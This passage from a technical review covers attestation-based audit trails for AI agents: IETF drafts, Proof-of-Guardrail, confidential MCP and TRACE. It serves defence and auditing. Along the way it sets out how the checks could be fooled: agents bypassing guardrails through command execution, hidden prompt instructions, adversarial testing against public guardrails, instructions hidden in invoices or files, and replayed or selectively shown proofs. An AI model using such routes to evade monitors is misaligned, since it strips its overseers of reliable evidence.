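In the first experiment, Sokolov used his own program as the verifier. For the second, he built and ran a local copy of Veraison, an open-source verifier that began at Arm and now belongs to a Linux Foundation consortium. He again used an emulated TPM, but this time he added the outcome digest to register 4 and put only the nonce in the report data.

Sokolov gave Veraison the public attestation key and the expected hash of registers 1 to 4, which already included the outcome of this run. A deployed verifier could not have that hash in advance, because it depends on the bank's reply. Sokolov describes this as a constraint of the experiment, and the run did not use the register calculation he recommends for real deployments.

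Veraison returned a signed result for each case, with an overall status and a number for each of several categories. AR4SI, a draft IETF vocabulary for attestation results, defines these numbers and groups them into four tiers: none, affirming, warning and contraindicated.

| Case | Overall status | Executables | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome in register 4 | Affirming | 2 | 0 |
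| Different outcome in register 4 | Contraindicated | 33 | 0 |
| One byte of the signed report altered | Contraindicated | 99 | 99 |

A 2 is an affirming value, a 0 means the verifier makes no assertion, and the 99s record a failed signature check. Sokolov repeated the first case's signature and register checks outside Veraison and got the same answer.

The result in the second row would be hard to use in an audit. Sokolov changed only the recorded outcome, but Veraison reported a problem with the machine's executables, the category for the programs it runs, because it had no data identifying one of the registers as a payment record. An auditor who saw the 33 couldn't tell whether the furniture maker had changed its software or its log. The 33 is also only a warning, while the overall status is contraindicated, so software that reads only the number might react differently from software that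 reads only the status. Sokolov asks the working group whether actions need their own category.

The run also exposed a gap in freshness checking. Veraison's unmodified TPM scheme checked the signature and the registers but never compared the nonce in the report with the nonce it had sent, so a report from October could pass in December if the registers still matched. Sokolov had already identified this gap in revision 05, although he did not test it by submitting an old report. He describes the scheme as a community-maintained example, not a production service.

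To repair this, the scheme has to extract the nonce from the signed report, and the verifier's policy has to compare it with the nonce the verifier sent and reject a mismatch. Software outside the verifier can make the comparison instead, as long as it rejects the report when the check fails. Revision 06 also requires the action claims to contain the expected nonce in any deployment where a record and its report are said to come from the same period. The verifier must reject the claims if they don't contain it.

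Much of the proposal remains untested. Veraison did not process the action claims, receive the record and the report in one message, or check whether a mandate allowed an action. The draft lists more cases for implementers to test, including replacing the mandate and reusing an action identifier. Neither experiment used a real agent or a physical TPM.

### Authorisation and platform state

A verifier can find that the furniture maker ran the approved orchestrator without knowing whether mandate M-17 covered the payment. Sokolov therefore gives every record two verdicts. The record and the operator's policy determine whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate. The attestation report determines whether the platform was attested, contested or expired. This makes nine combinations, of which these five show the main differences:

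| Authorisation | Platform | In the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | Attested | The approved orchestrator pays 4,000 euros within the cap |
| Unauthorised | Attested | A bug makes the approved orchestrator pay 6,000 euros, which it records correctly |
| Indeterminate | Attested | The mandate is missing, so the auditor can't check the cap |
| Authorised | Contested | The record shows 4,000 euros, but the machine had loaded different software |
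| Authorised | Expired | The record is within the cap, but its report answers an older nonce |

A single "valid" or "invalid" result would hide these differences. A contested platform means investigating the machine, while an unauthorised payment from an attested platform points to a problem with the agent or its rules. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure, because the log shows nothing wrong and only the hardware evidence contradicts it. His first experiment produced three of the nine combinations, all with an action he had defined as authorised.

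In the draft's example, which is close to the furniture maker's, a person approves a mandate for an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before an expiry date. The verifier assesses the machine. The relying party then separately checks that the mandate is valid and covers the supplier and amount, that the hashes match the records it has seen, and that nobody has used the action identifier before. Without that last check, someone could present record 812 twice to justify two payments of 4,000 euros, and the attestation report would be genuine both times.

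A hash of the mandate shows what the finance director signed, but not whether the mandate was still in force when the payment was made. If she withdrew M-17 at 13:00, the payment at 14:02 was unauthorised even though every hash matches. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) treats authorisation as a state that changes over time, and argues that auditors need to follow those changes across systems. The furniture maker would have to keep a dated record of the withdrawal that its own staff could not delete unnoticed.

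Whether a report counts as expired depends on why someone is checking it. A bank that checks a report before releasing money needs it to be recent. An auditor reading the log in December needs to know whether the report for record 812 was fresh on 6 October, so its age in December is no reason to reject it. To establish that it was fresh, she needs reliable evidence of when the verifier issued the nonce and received the answer, which the report itself doesn't provide.

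### Why the action is still self-reported

Sokolov states that binding a record to an attestation report does not provide independent evidence of what the agent did. The TPM receives a hash from the orchestrator and signs it. It has no connection to the bank and can't check what the hash represents. If the orchestrator reports that the bank accepted 4,000 euros when it accepted 6,000, the TPM still signs the hash.

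As before, measuring the orchestrator exposes a copy altered to write 4,000 instead of 6,000. An altered orchestrator would pass if the deployment measured only the startup code and the model. The deployment therefore has to measure the orchestrator too, or otherwise connect the record-signing key to the attested state. Sokolov's Veraison run did not connect the key to that state.

Even an approved orchestrator can receive a false reply, so Sokolov treats a report of success as the application's claim unless independent evidence, such as the bank statement, confirms the effect.

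Sokolov goes further in his earlier preprint, concluding that a reviewer can trace an output to an attested, authorised origin "without taking the operator's word for any step". The draft's narrower position is more convincing, because the outcome still comes from the operator's software. The binding makes the operator commit to one account of the payment at the time, and makes that account hard to replace afterwards.

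### What to record: the Birkholz draft

The action evidence package describes a single action and contains little about the conversation that led to it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another individual IETF draft, focuses on that conversation. It defines a common format for an agent's whole session, so that auditors don't need a different tool for each vendor's logs. Henk Birkholz is also the first author of RFC 9334, the attestation architecture that Sokolov builds on.

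The format has five kinds of entry: messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. For the furniture maker, a message might contain the timber merchant's invoice. A tool call would contain the order to pay 4,000 euros, and a tool result would contain the bank's reply, with a shared identifier linking the two. The reasoning entry could help explain why the agent paid, if the model's provider makes the reasoning available. Some providers encrypt it, so the auditor would need their cooperation to read it.

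When an agent misreads an invoice or follows instructions hidden in one, the conversation record gives an auditor more evidence than the action claims do. The action claims would show the payment and its mandate, while the conversation record could show the hidden text that prompted the payment. The conversation record also contains much more private information, including supplier details and perhaps passwords that someone pasted into a prompt.

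The session's signature comes later than the per-action binding. Birkholz and colleagues require software that builds a record during a conversation to sign it at the end or at defined checkpoints, and nobody can detect a change made before the software signs. If the furniture maker's agent runs all day and signs in the evening, the company's staff could alter the entry for the 14:02 payment during the afternoon. In Sokolov's design, the orchestrator would request a report for that payment as soon as it had the outcome.

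The format has a field that identifies the recording software separately from the agent, so a reader can see whether the agent recorded itself. The name is also only a claim, though a measurement of the recorder would support it. The format is designed to fit into attestation evidence, but it doesn't specify a per-action binding like Sokolov's.

In slides for an IETF meeting, Birkholz and colleagues promised "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". The security section of their draft contradicts this, stating that a valid signature doesn't guarantee truthful contents and that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries. According to the IETF (2026) minutes of 22 July, the draft was presented as a possible extension to the VCON working group, which is developing a format for recorded conversations. Birkholz and colleagues renewed the draft on 31 August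 2026.

The two drafts can work together. Sokolov allows an action evidence package to refer to a conversation record by its hash, or to include the record in the token if the encoding permits. An auditor could start with the 4,000 euro payment, check its attestation report and read the conversation behind it. The hash would show that the conversation record had not changed since the orchestrator created the package, but it would cover only the entries that the recorder kept.

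## Proof-of-Guardrail: attesting the program wrapped around an agent

Sokolov tested his binding with an artificial record on an emulated TPM. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a working agent inside a commercial TEE and let the people chatting with it ask for proof. Their paper, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, comes from Sahara AI, a company that develops agent software, and the University of Southern California.

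Jin and colleagues are concerned about false advertising: a developer can claim that its agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that checks the agent's messages and tool calls against some rule, and then switch the guardrail off. Users see only the replies, so they can't tell. Publishing the whole agent would let them check, but developers treat their prompts as trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore split the software into a public part, which anyone can read and the TEE measures, and a private part that runs inside the public part.

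In the payment case, the furniture maker is the developer and the auditor is the user. The guardrail could be the code that compares each payment with the 5,000 euro cap.

### How the proof works

1. The developer starts an AWS Nitro Enclave from an image that contains the guardrail and a wrapper program. The Nitro Hypervisor measures the image.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent, including its system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. The agent arrives after the measuring, so changing it doesn't change the measurement.
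3. For each input, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to the input, the tool calls and the output.
4. The wrapper hashes the input and the response together and requests an attestation report with that hash in the report data.
5. The user checks the report's signature, compares the measurement with the value expected for the public code, and recomputes the hash from the input and response.

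In symbols:

```
response    = wrapper( input, private agent )
report data = Hash( input, response )
report      = Sign( attestation key; measurement of wrapper, report data )
```

Jin and colleagues built this around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat services, with GPT-5.1 as its model. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a model only through a local proxy, which applies the guardrail to all traffic in both directions. If the model proposed a payment of 6,000 euros, the guardrail could block it before OpenClaw sent the order.

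But the report data doesn't cover that order. If the agent pays the timber merchant and replies "Invoice paid", the hash covers the request and those two words, but not the 4,000-euro payment. To provide an action log, the wrapper would also have to hash the payment order and the bank's answer, as Sokolov's package does.

### Tampering, speed and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch these three attacks, so the results show only that the implementation uses them correctly. Jin and colleagues did not test replaying an old proof or escaping the guardrail from inside the enclave.

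They also timed the system on two sets of test questions. ToxicChat contains messages to chatbots, some of them harmful, and FacTool-KBQA contains factual questions.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat: safety check | 547 ms | 421 ms | 29.7% |
| ToxicChat: response | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38.0% |
| FacTool-KBQA: fact check | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 27.8% |
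| FacTool-KBQA: response | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the mean of the two ToxicChat rows, but the mean of all four rows is about 30%. They attribute the extra time to encryption and to the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic. Generating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. For a payment agent, the choice of guardrail would affect latency more than the enclave would, since the fact checker took 16 seconds even without an enclave.

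The enclave ran on a machine that costs $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that can run OpenClaw. The difference comes from the size of the machine, since AWS charges nothing extra for enclaves. The enclave needs the larger machine because its entire software, including a Linux kernel, has to fit in memory, and AWS doesn't offer enclaves on the small machine's product line. A company that already rents a machine of the larger size would pay no more.

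### Which measurement to check

According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, PCR0 in a Nitro report measures the whole image, PCR1 the kernel and startup files, and PCR2 the application. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, on the project's website, tells users to compare only PCR2. PCR2 would therefore still match if a developer ran the guardrail's unmodified files on an altered kernel that changes the guardrail's verdicts in memory.

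PCR0 would expose the altered kernel. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a review by the security firm Trail of Bits, recommends checking PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2. AWS joins the parts of the image before hashing them, without marking the boundaries between them, so someone could move bytes between neighbouring parts without changing PCR0. The reviewers knew of no way to exploit this. Checking PCR1 and PCR2 would reveal bytes moved between the startup files and the application, but not between the kernel and the startup files, because AWS joins those two parts in the same way to compute PCR1.

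The user also needs a reliable expected value. Sahara AI lets users compute it from an image the developer released or from one they rebuild from source. Using the released image shows only that the developer ran what it published. Rebuilding relies on AWS's build tool, which Trail of Bits found inserts a precompiled startup program and driver into the image. The hashes of both files differed among the three places Trail of Bits obtained them. Users have to trust AWS for these files, as they already do for the attestation key and the machine.

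### What the measurement leaves out

The proof does not cover the private agent, which is its largest omission. The furniture maker could add an instruction to the agent's prompt to treat every invoice from a certain address as approved. If the guardrail checked only the cap, it would pass every payment on those invoices that was within the cap, and every proof would verify.

An agent that can run its own commands inside the enclave is more dangerous. The enclave contains a small attestation server that returns a signed report covering the data it receives. With enough access, the agent could send that server text the guardrail had never checked. In the company blog post *ClawGuard*, Jin calls the system a research prototype and says the assurance assumes "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts, not executable code, in the private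 part and fixing any weakness in the public wrapper.

The model also runs outside the enclave. Jin and colleagues called all their models through outside services, and the measured code specifies which service to call and how. The code can also require a particular security certificate, which shows that the genuine service answered but not which model it ran. If the provider replaced GPT-5.1 with a cheaper model under the same name, the measurement would stay the same.

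The guardrails also have this problem. The safety guardrail uses an outside service, OpenRouter, to send each message to Llama Guard 3-8B, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The measurement covers the code that requests the classification and acts on it, but not the model itself. The fact checker, Loki, relies on web searches, whose results can change from day to day. A check of the payment cap would give the auditor firmer evidence because the whole comparison can run inside the enclave, though she would still need the bank statement to confirm what the bank did.

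### Freshness without a nonce

The sample report on Sahara AI's page contains no nonce. The input can serve as one if it is unpredictable and the wrapper hashes it. If the auditor adds a random string to her question, nobody could have computed the hash before she sent it, so the report must be new. If she only asks an ordinary question such as "Did you pay the timber merchant?", the furniture maker could send last month's answer and report, and both would verify.

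An invoice is a weaker substitute for a nonce because the auditor didn't choose it. The furniture maker may have had the timber merchant's invoice for weeks. A matching hash shows that the wrapper produced its response after someone wrote the invoice, but not that it did so on 6 October.

In the version that Jin and colleagues demonstrated on Telegram, the hash covers only the response, not the input. Suppose the auditor asks, "Did you make any payment above 5,000 euros?" The furniture maker, which relays her messages, changes the figure to 50,000. The agent truthfully answers "No", and the proof verifies. She could ask the agent to include a random string in its reply, which would show that the answer was new but not which question the agent had received.

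Every Nitro report also contains the time AWS's system created it, according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*. The operator doesn't write this timestamp, so it is better evidence than the "14:02" in record 812. The auditor can compare it with her own clock and reject a report that is too old, as the IETF's *RFC 9334* describes. Sahara AI's verification steps don't include this check.

A recent timestamp, like a nonce, shows that the report is recent but not when the action it describes took place. An agent that says on 6 October that it has paid an invoice may have paid it in September.

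### Proofs on request do not make a log

Jin and colleagues' design produces a report for every input, but in their demonstration the agent requests one when a user asks or when it judges a question important enough. The user then types a command, and the proxy returns the latest full report in the chat.

A collection of such proofs is a poor substitute for a log. The furniture maker could show valid proofs for the payments of 4,000 and 780 euros and none for the 9,000 euro payment. Nothing would appear to be missing, because the proofs have no sequence numbers and don't refer to one another. The company could also run a second agent without a guardrail and send a request to the enclave only when someone asked for proof.

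Issuing a report for every input would help only if the wrapper also chained its records, sent each new hash to an outside witness before paying, and had sole access to the bank account.

### When the guardrail runs and still fails

A valid proof doesn't mean that the guardrail's verdict was right. Jin and colleagues measured how often their two guardrails were correct. Precision is the share of a guardrail's labels that are right, and recall is the share of actual cases that it finds.

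| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Llama Guard missed 46% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it labelled unsafe were safe. Loki caught most false statements but rejected 39% of the true ones. These rates apply to models that judge language. Code that compares 6,000 with 5,000 doesn't have an error rate of this kind, although it can contain a bug or use the wrong cap.

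Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can make the errors more frequent by testing prompts against a private copy until the agent produces misleading answers that pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs while giving users false advice. They say a proof should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

Proof-of-Guardrail recommends that users demand proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and attacked, with the wider community deciding which ones qualify. This is sensible, since few people chatting with an agent will read its guardrail's code. But it makes the value of the proof depend on a list of approved guardrails that doesn't exist yet, and a developer could still practise getting past any guardrail on the list.

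### Measuring the model and its instructions

By contrast, a government agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications needs to keep its scoring rules secret, because applicants who knew them could write for the model instead of describing good research. But a rejected applicant may want to know whether the agency used the rules and the model it had announced. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes measuring the rules and the model without publishing them.

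In his design, the TEE's measurement covers the software that runs the model, the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves), the scoring rules and the prompt template. Before the first application arrives, the agency signs a list of the approved hashes and submits it to a transparency log. An outside verifier compares the running system with that list, so the agency can't quietly change what counts as approved afterwards.

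Each evaluation then produces a signed bundle with hashes of the applicant's original file, a cleaned version of its text, the full input to the model and the output. The bundle also includes the output itself, the attestation report and a timestamp from an outside authority. The TEE creates the signing key, and the attestation report certifies it.

| Part of the system | Jin and colleagues | Bicakci |
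|---|---|---|
| Rules | Public, with their code in the measurement | Secret, but in the measurement |
| Prompt | Private part not in the measurement | Secret, but in the measurement |
| Model | Outside service, not in the measurement | Weights in the measurement |
| Input | In the hash, except in the demonstration | In the hash, before and after cleaning |
| Stage reached | Working prototype | Design only |

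Measuring the model reveals a substitution. If the agency had tested one model for bias and then used a cheaper one, the measurement would no longer match the list. Jin and colleagues' system can't detect that change. Measuring the prompt also reveals a substitution, and the prompt can stay private. The furniture maker could commit to its agent's prompt by hash and show the text only to the auditor. She would then either find the instruction about approved invoices or see from the hash that the company had given her a different text.

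Someone independent has to read the secret material, because a matching hash shows only that the agency used the same rules throughout, and those rules may be unfair. Bicakci says attestation certifies that the approved model processed the unmodified input, not that the score was right. He also sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list of approved hashes itself, and would prefer that a regulator or another outside body do it.

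The cleaning step is a weak point because the attestation report doesn't cover the software that does it. Applicants may hide instructions to the model in white text or file metadata, so this software, which runs outside the TEE, strips each file to its visible text and records anything suspicious. An auditor who wants to know whether it removed a relevant paragraph has to clean the original file again with the agency's published method and compare the hashes.

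### What the GPU has to attest

Bicakci describes attestation by the CPU and names Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP as suitable hardware. But the models he has in mind have tens of billions of weights, and operators normally run models that large on GPUs. A CPU's report doesn't establish that the GPU is genuine or that it protects the model, so the design needs evidence from both.

NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU starts in a protected state and the system encrypts the GPU's connection to the CPU. The verifier then needs an attestation report for the confidential virtual machine and another for the GPU.

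A GPU's report is checked much like a CPU's. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the first step for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, in which the verifier sends a nonce and the GPU returns a signed report that includes it. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, the GPU derives its attestation key from a secret built into the chip and measurements of its firmware. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The report contains 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware versions. The verifier uses those versions to download the expected values from NVIDIA, then compares them with the records.

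These records cover components such as firmware and configuration. The model's weights reach the GPU later, so software in the virtual machine has to hash them before sending them to the GPU over the encrypted connection. The auditor would learn the model's identity from the CPU side and use the GPU's report to confirm that genuine hardware in the right mode had received it.

The two reports also have to describe the same system, or an operator could combine a good CPU report from one machine with a good GPU report from another. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters of machines, puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report and treats the CPU as the trust anchor. The GPU's evidence is therefore of little use if an attacker can forge the CPU's report.

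Model owners have their own reason to set this up, which is to keep their weights from whoever runs the machine. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a service that releases a model's decryption key only after the hardware passes attestation. The same page states that the operator can still stop the software at any time, which leaves room for abuse in grant scoring.

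### Why a rerun can give a different answer

A measured model can give different outputs for the same input, because the software usually picks each token (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities the model computes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of scoring an application 7 and a 40% chance of scoring it 8. If the agency's run produces a 7, an auditor who runs the same measured model on the same text has a 40% chance of getting an 8, and the difference wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the score.

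Because of this randomness, a dishonest agency could also run the application several times, stop the software whenever the score was too high, and submit only the bundle with the score it wanted. That bundle would verify, because the approved model did produce that score. To prevent this, the TEE could register each application with an outside witness before scoring it and allow only one attempt. Bicakci's design logs the hashes of each application before scoring, and the TEE checks its input against that log, but he doesn't describe a limit on attempts.

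Fixing the random choice might help with both problems. There are two ways to do this, though neither guarantees the same output, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out. One is to reuse the seed, the starting value from which software generates its random numbers, because the same seed gives the same sequence. Bicakci's bundle doesn't list a seed, but the TEE could take it from the witness and record it. The other is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token.

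The remaining differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010
```

In the first line, each 4 disappears when the computer rounds 1004 to 1000. A model adds very long lists of numbers, and GPUs split each list into parts that they add in parallel. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software splits the work differently on different types of GPU. The number of requests a server handles together can also change the order of addition, so the result may depend on how many other people are using the model.

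These errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can put the second ahead of the first. The model then continues from a different word, and the rest of the answer may diverge. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and others that used greedy decoding with 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and models that reason at length diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

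A recorded seed doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose one GPU computes the probability of a 7 as 0.6000 and another computes it as 0.6002. If the software picks 7 whenever its random number is below that probability, a seed that produces 0.6001 gives an 8 on the first GPU and a 7 on the second.

Engineers can remove much of this variation by making the system somewhat slower or less flexible. *DiFR* (2025) notes that an auditor can check for exact equality if the model, software and device type stay fixed and the software gives the same result at any batch size. *EigenAI* (2026) enforces bit-identical results so that several parties can repeat a computation and settle a dispute by comparing outputs. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens quickly, then replays them in a fixed order and discards any that don't match before the user sees them.

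Cooper and colleagues used a set order for the additions in the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic. With this change, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical bits in seven test cases. With the best earlier method, none of the seven cases matched on all three. Their method doesn't cover the attention calculation or the step that picks the token, whose results could still differ between GPUs.

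Some of the differences in output came from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, one of the models tested, inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, and as a result up to 37.6% of the prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs. An auditor who reruns an October evaluation in December would have the same problem unless the log preserved the exact text that the model received, including the date.

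An exact rerun matters less to the furniture maker's auditor, because she can find out whether a payment broke the cap without reproducing the model's proposal. If the log contains the order that the wrapper checked, she can repeat the comparison on any computer and confirm that a payment of 4,000 is under the 5,000 cap and one of 6,000 is over it. She would need to rerun the model only to investigate why it had proposed the payment, and a different answer would prove little about that.

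## TRACE: a proposed standard record signed inside the protected environment

Sokolov, Jin and colleagues, and Bicakci each designed a different form of evidence, so an auditor whose clients used all three would need three sets of checking tools. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format. OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside TEEs, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. OPAQUE introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it.

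TRACE combines existing standards, including the Entity Attestation Token from Sokolov's draft, into one signed document called a Trust Record. The format is still changing. *TRACE v0.1*, a page on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, warns of breaking changes before version 1.0, and the reference software's current documentation already refers to version 0.2. The organisation of the work is also unsettled. Both August announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine corrected its report after learning that the statements no longer mentioned the coalition.

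### A Trust Record, field by field

The v0.1 example describes an agent named "payments-processor", which is similar to the furniture maker's agent. The last column of the table below lists what an auditor would need, besides the record itself, to check each field.

| Field | Content | What the auditor also needs |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | Version of the format | Nothing |
| `iat` | Time of issue | A trusted clock or outside timestamp |
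| `subject` | The agent's identity | Confirmation from whoever assigned the identity |
| `model` | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | The weights, or evidence from the provider |
| `runtime` | Type of TEE, measurement and a link to the manufacturer | The attestation report and a reference value |
| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | The text of the rules |
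| `data_class` | A sensitivity label, here "confidential" | The data, or trust in whoever labelled it |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the tool calls and their number | The calls |
| `build_provenance` | Build service, hash and security level of the build | The build service's signed statement |
| `appraisal` | A verifier's verdict, its address and its policy | The verifier's signature on the verdict |
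| `transparency` | Address of an entry in a public register | The register's proof that it holds the entry |
| `cnf` | A public key | Evidence that the TEE holds the private half |

The build field follows SLSA, a framework for grading how well a build process resists tampering. At level 2, used in the example, a hosted build service signs a statement of what it built. The auditor can trace the program to its source code from that statement, but she has to trust the build service unless she can reproduce the build herself.

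In the example, the `rim_uri` link in the runtime field points to AMD's service for supplying the certificates of its chips' attestation keys. It doesn't point to a reference integrity manifest (RIM), the list of expected measurements that its name refers to. The certificates help to show that a chip is genuine, but AMD can't tell the auditor which measurement the furniture maker's software should have.

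The dates in the example also conflict. The record's time of issue is 23 June 2025, but the address of its register entry includes a time on 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in an invented record. With a real record, the auditor should compare the time of issue with the time the register received the entry, because the record contains no nonce and the furniture maker may control the clock.

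### Confidential MCP

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to databases, payment services and other software. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* points out that the protocol has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before a tool carries it out. Confidential MCP, the reference implementation of TRACE, adds that step in a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and can run in a TEE. The project's documentation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, describes the procedure:

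1. Before accepting any calls, the gateway hashes its installed code, rules and configuration and ties the result to an attestation report.
2. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway instead of directly to the tool.
3. The gateway compares the call with rules written in Cedar, a language for access policies, and then allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. The gateway adds the call and its decision to a hash chain.
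5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE Claim, its version of a Trust Record.

The furniture maker's cap might look like this in Cedar, alongside a rule that permits payments to approved suppliers:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 5000 };
```

By default, the gateway would forward a payment of 4,000 euros and refuse one of 6,000. In "advisory" mode it would log the refusal but still forward the payment, and in "silent" mode it would neither log nor block. The rules have the same hash in all three modes, so an auditor who recognises the hash still has to read the mode beside it.

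Only the gateway needs to run in the TEE, where the agent it controls can't reach it. The furniture maker could leave its orchestrator where it is, but the orchestrator would remain unmeasured, and if it had its own bank credentials it could pay without going through the gateway. The documentation lists an experimental sandbox for confining agents on Linux, but a simpler precaution is to give the bank credentials only to software that accepts orders from the gateway.

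That software also has to be trustworthy. Siddique, who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, states in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026) that a claim covers the gateway but not the tool server, which receives an approved call and carries it out. If the furniture maker runs the tool server for its bank, it could raise an approved payment from 4,000 euros to 6,000, and the claim would still show an approved payment. The project plans to extend attestation to tool servers.

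The gateway's automatic hardware setting could select the weaker evidence on a confidential virtual machine that also offers a virtual TPM. The documentation rates a TPM as "medium" assurance and AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX as "high", but the setting checks for an Azure confidential virtual machine first, then a TPM, and only then the other AMD and Intel environments, and it uses the first one it finds. The June documentation, PyPI's *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, gave the opposite order, with software as the last resort. In the current version, the gateway does not start without suitable hardware unless the operator switches on a development mode, in which it signs claims without hardware proof.

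Siddique said in July that the project had tested its checking software on a genuine AMD report from Azure and a genuine Intel report from Google's cloud. It had not yet done the same for TPMs.

### One attestation report for many records

Sokolov's orchestrator requests a report for each action. Confidential MCP uses an attested signing key instead. With such a key, one report commits to the public half, and the private half then signs every record:

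```
report data = Hash( public key, nonce )
report      = Sign( attestation key; measurement, report data )
signature n = Sign( private key; record n )     for n = 1, 2, 3, ...
```

The auditor checks the report once and then needs only the public key to check each record. An Internet-Draft on the IETF site (2026) describes a general version, which puts the public key in the `cnf` field of hardware-signed evidence. The attester must also prove that it holds the private key, for example by using it to set up an encrypted connection. Otherwise someone could copy another machine's evidence and present it as their own.

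The following comparison of the two methods for 10,000 actions assumes that a report takes 98 milliseconds, as Jin and colleagues measured, and occupies 1,184 bytes, the size of an AMD SEV-SNP report. It also assumes that a signature takes 0.1 milliseconds, which is a cautious estimate.

| Cost for 10,000 actions | A new report for each | One attested key |
|---|---|---|
| Making the reports | 980 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
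| Making the signatures | Not needed | 1 second |
| Storing the reports | 11.8 MB | 1.2 kB |
| Storing the signatures, at 64 bytes each | Not needed | 640 kB |

The attested key reduces about 16 minutes of work to about one second. The saving hardly matters to a company that makes 200 payments a day, because it would spread the 16 minutes over 50 days. It matters more for an agent that makes several tool calls a second. Sokolov's method also requires a verifier to send a nonce for every action, whereas software with an attested key can keep signing while the verifier is offline.

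However, using one report for many actions makes the key more useful to a thief. Someone who extracts it from the TEE can sign any number of false records that verify under the original report. If each action needed its own report, the thief would also have to obtain a new one from the hardware every time. Side-channel attacks on the TEE are one way to steal a key, and *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that the project's documentation excludes them.

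A new report may contain old information about the software. AMD SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine when it starts, so a second report contains the same launch measurement as the first, even if an intruder has since taken over a program inside. TPM registers and Intel TDX's runtime registers can record later changes, but only if software in the machine measures them.

Confidential MCP treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours by default and makes a new one whenever it reloads its rules. A gateway that renewed its report daily would need 50 reports to cover the furniture maker's 10,000 payments, and producing them would take about five seconds in total.

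Long-term storage is another problem because the key in the v0.1 example and the newer Ed25519 keys of Confidential MCP rely on elliptic curves. A sufficiently large quantum computer could compute the private key from the public one, and the computer's operator could then sign false records that appear to be years old. According to Mboizi, TII has contributed methods meant to withstand this, though none of these keys use them. Entering records in a transparency log early would also help, since a forger couldn't add a backdated record to last year's log.

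### How the key is tied to the hardware

An auditor can't tell from the public key in a Trust Record alone whether a TEE created that key. Suppose the furniture maker generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop. It copies the approved orchestrator's measurement into the `runtime` field, writes "affirming" in the `appraisal` field, puts its own public key in `cnf` and signs the result. The signature verifies, because the auditor checks it with the key the furniture maker supplied.

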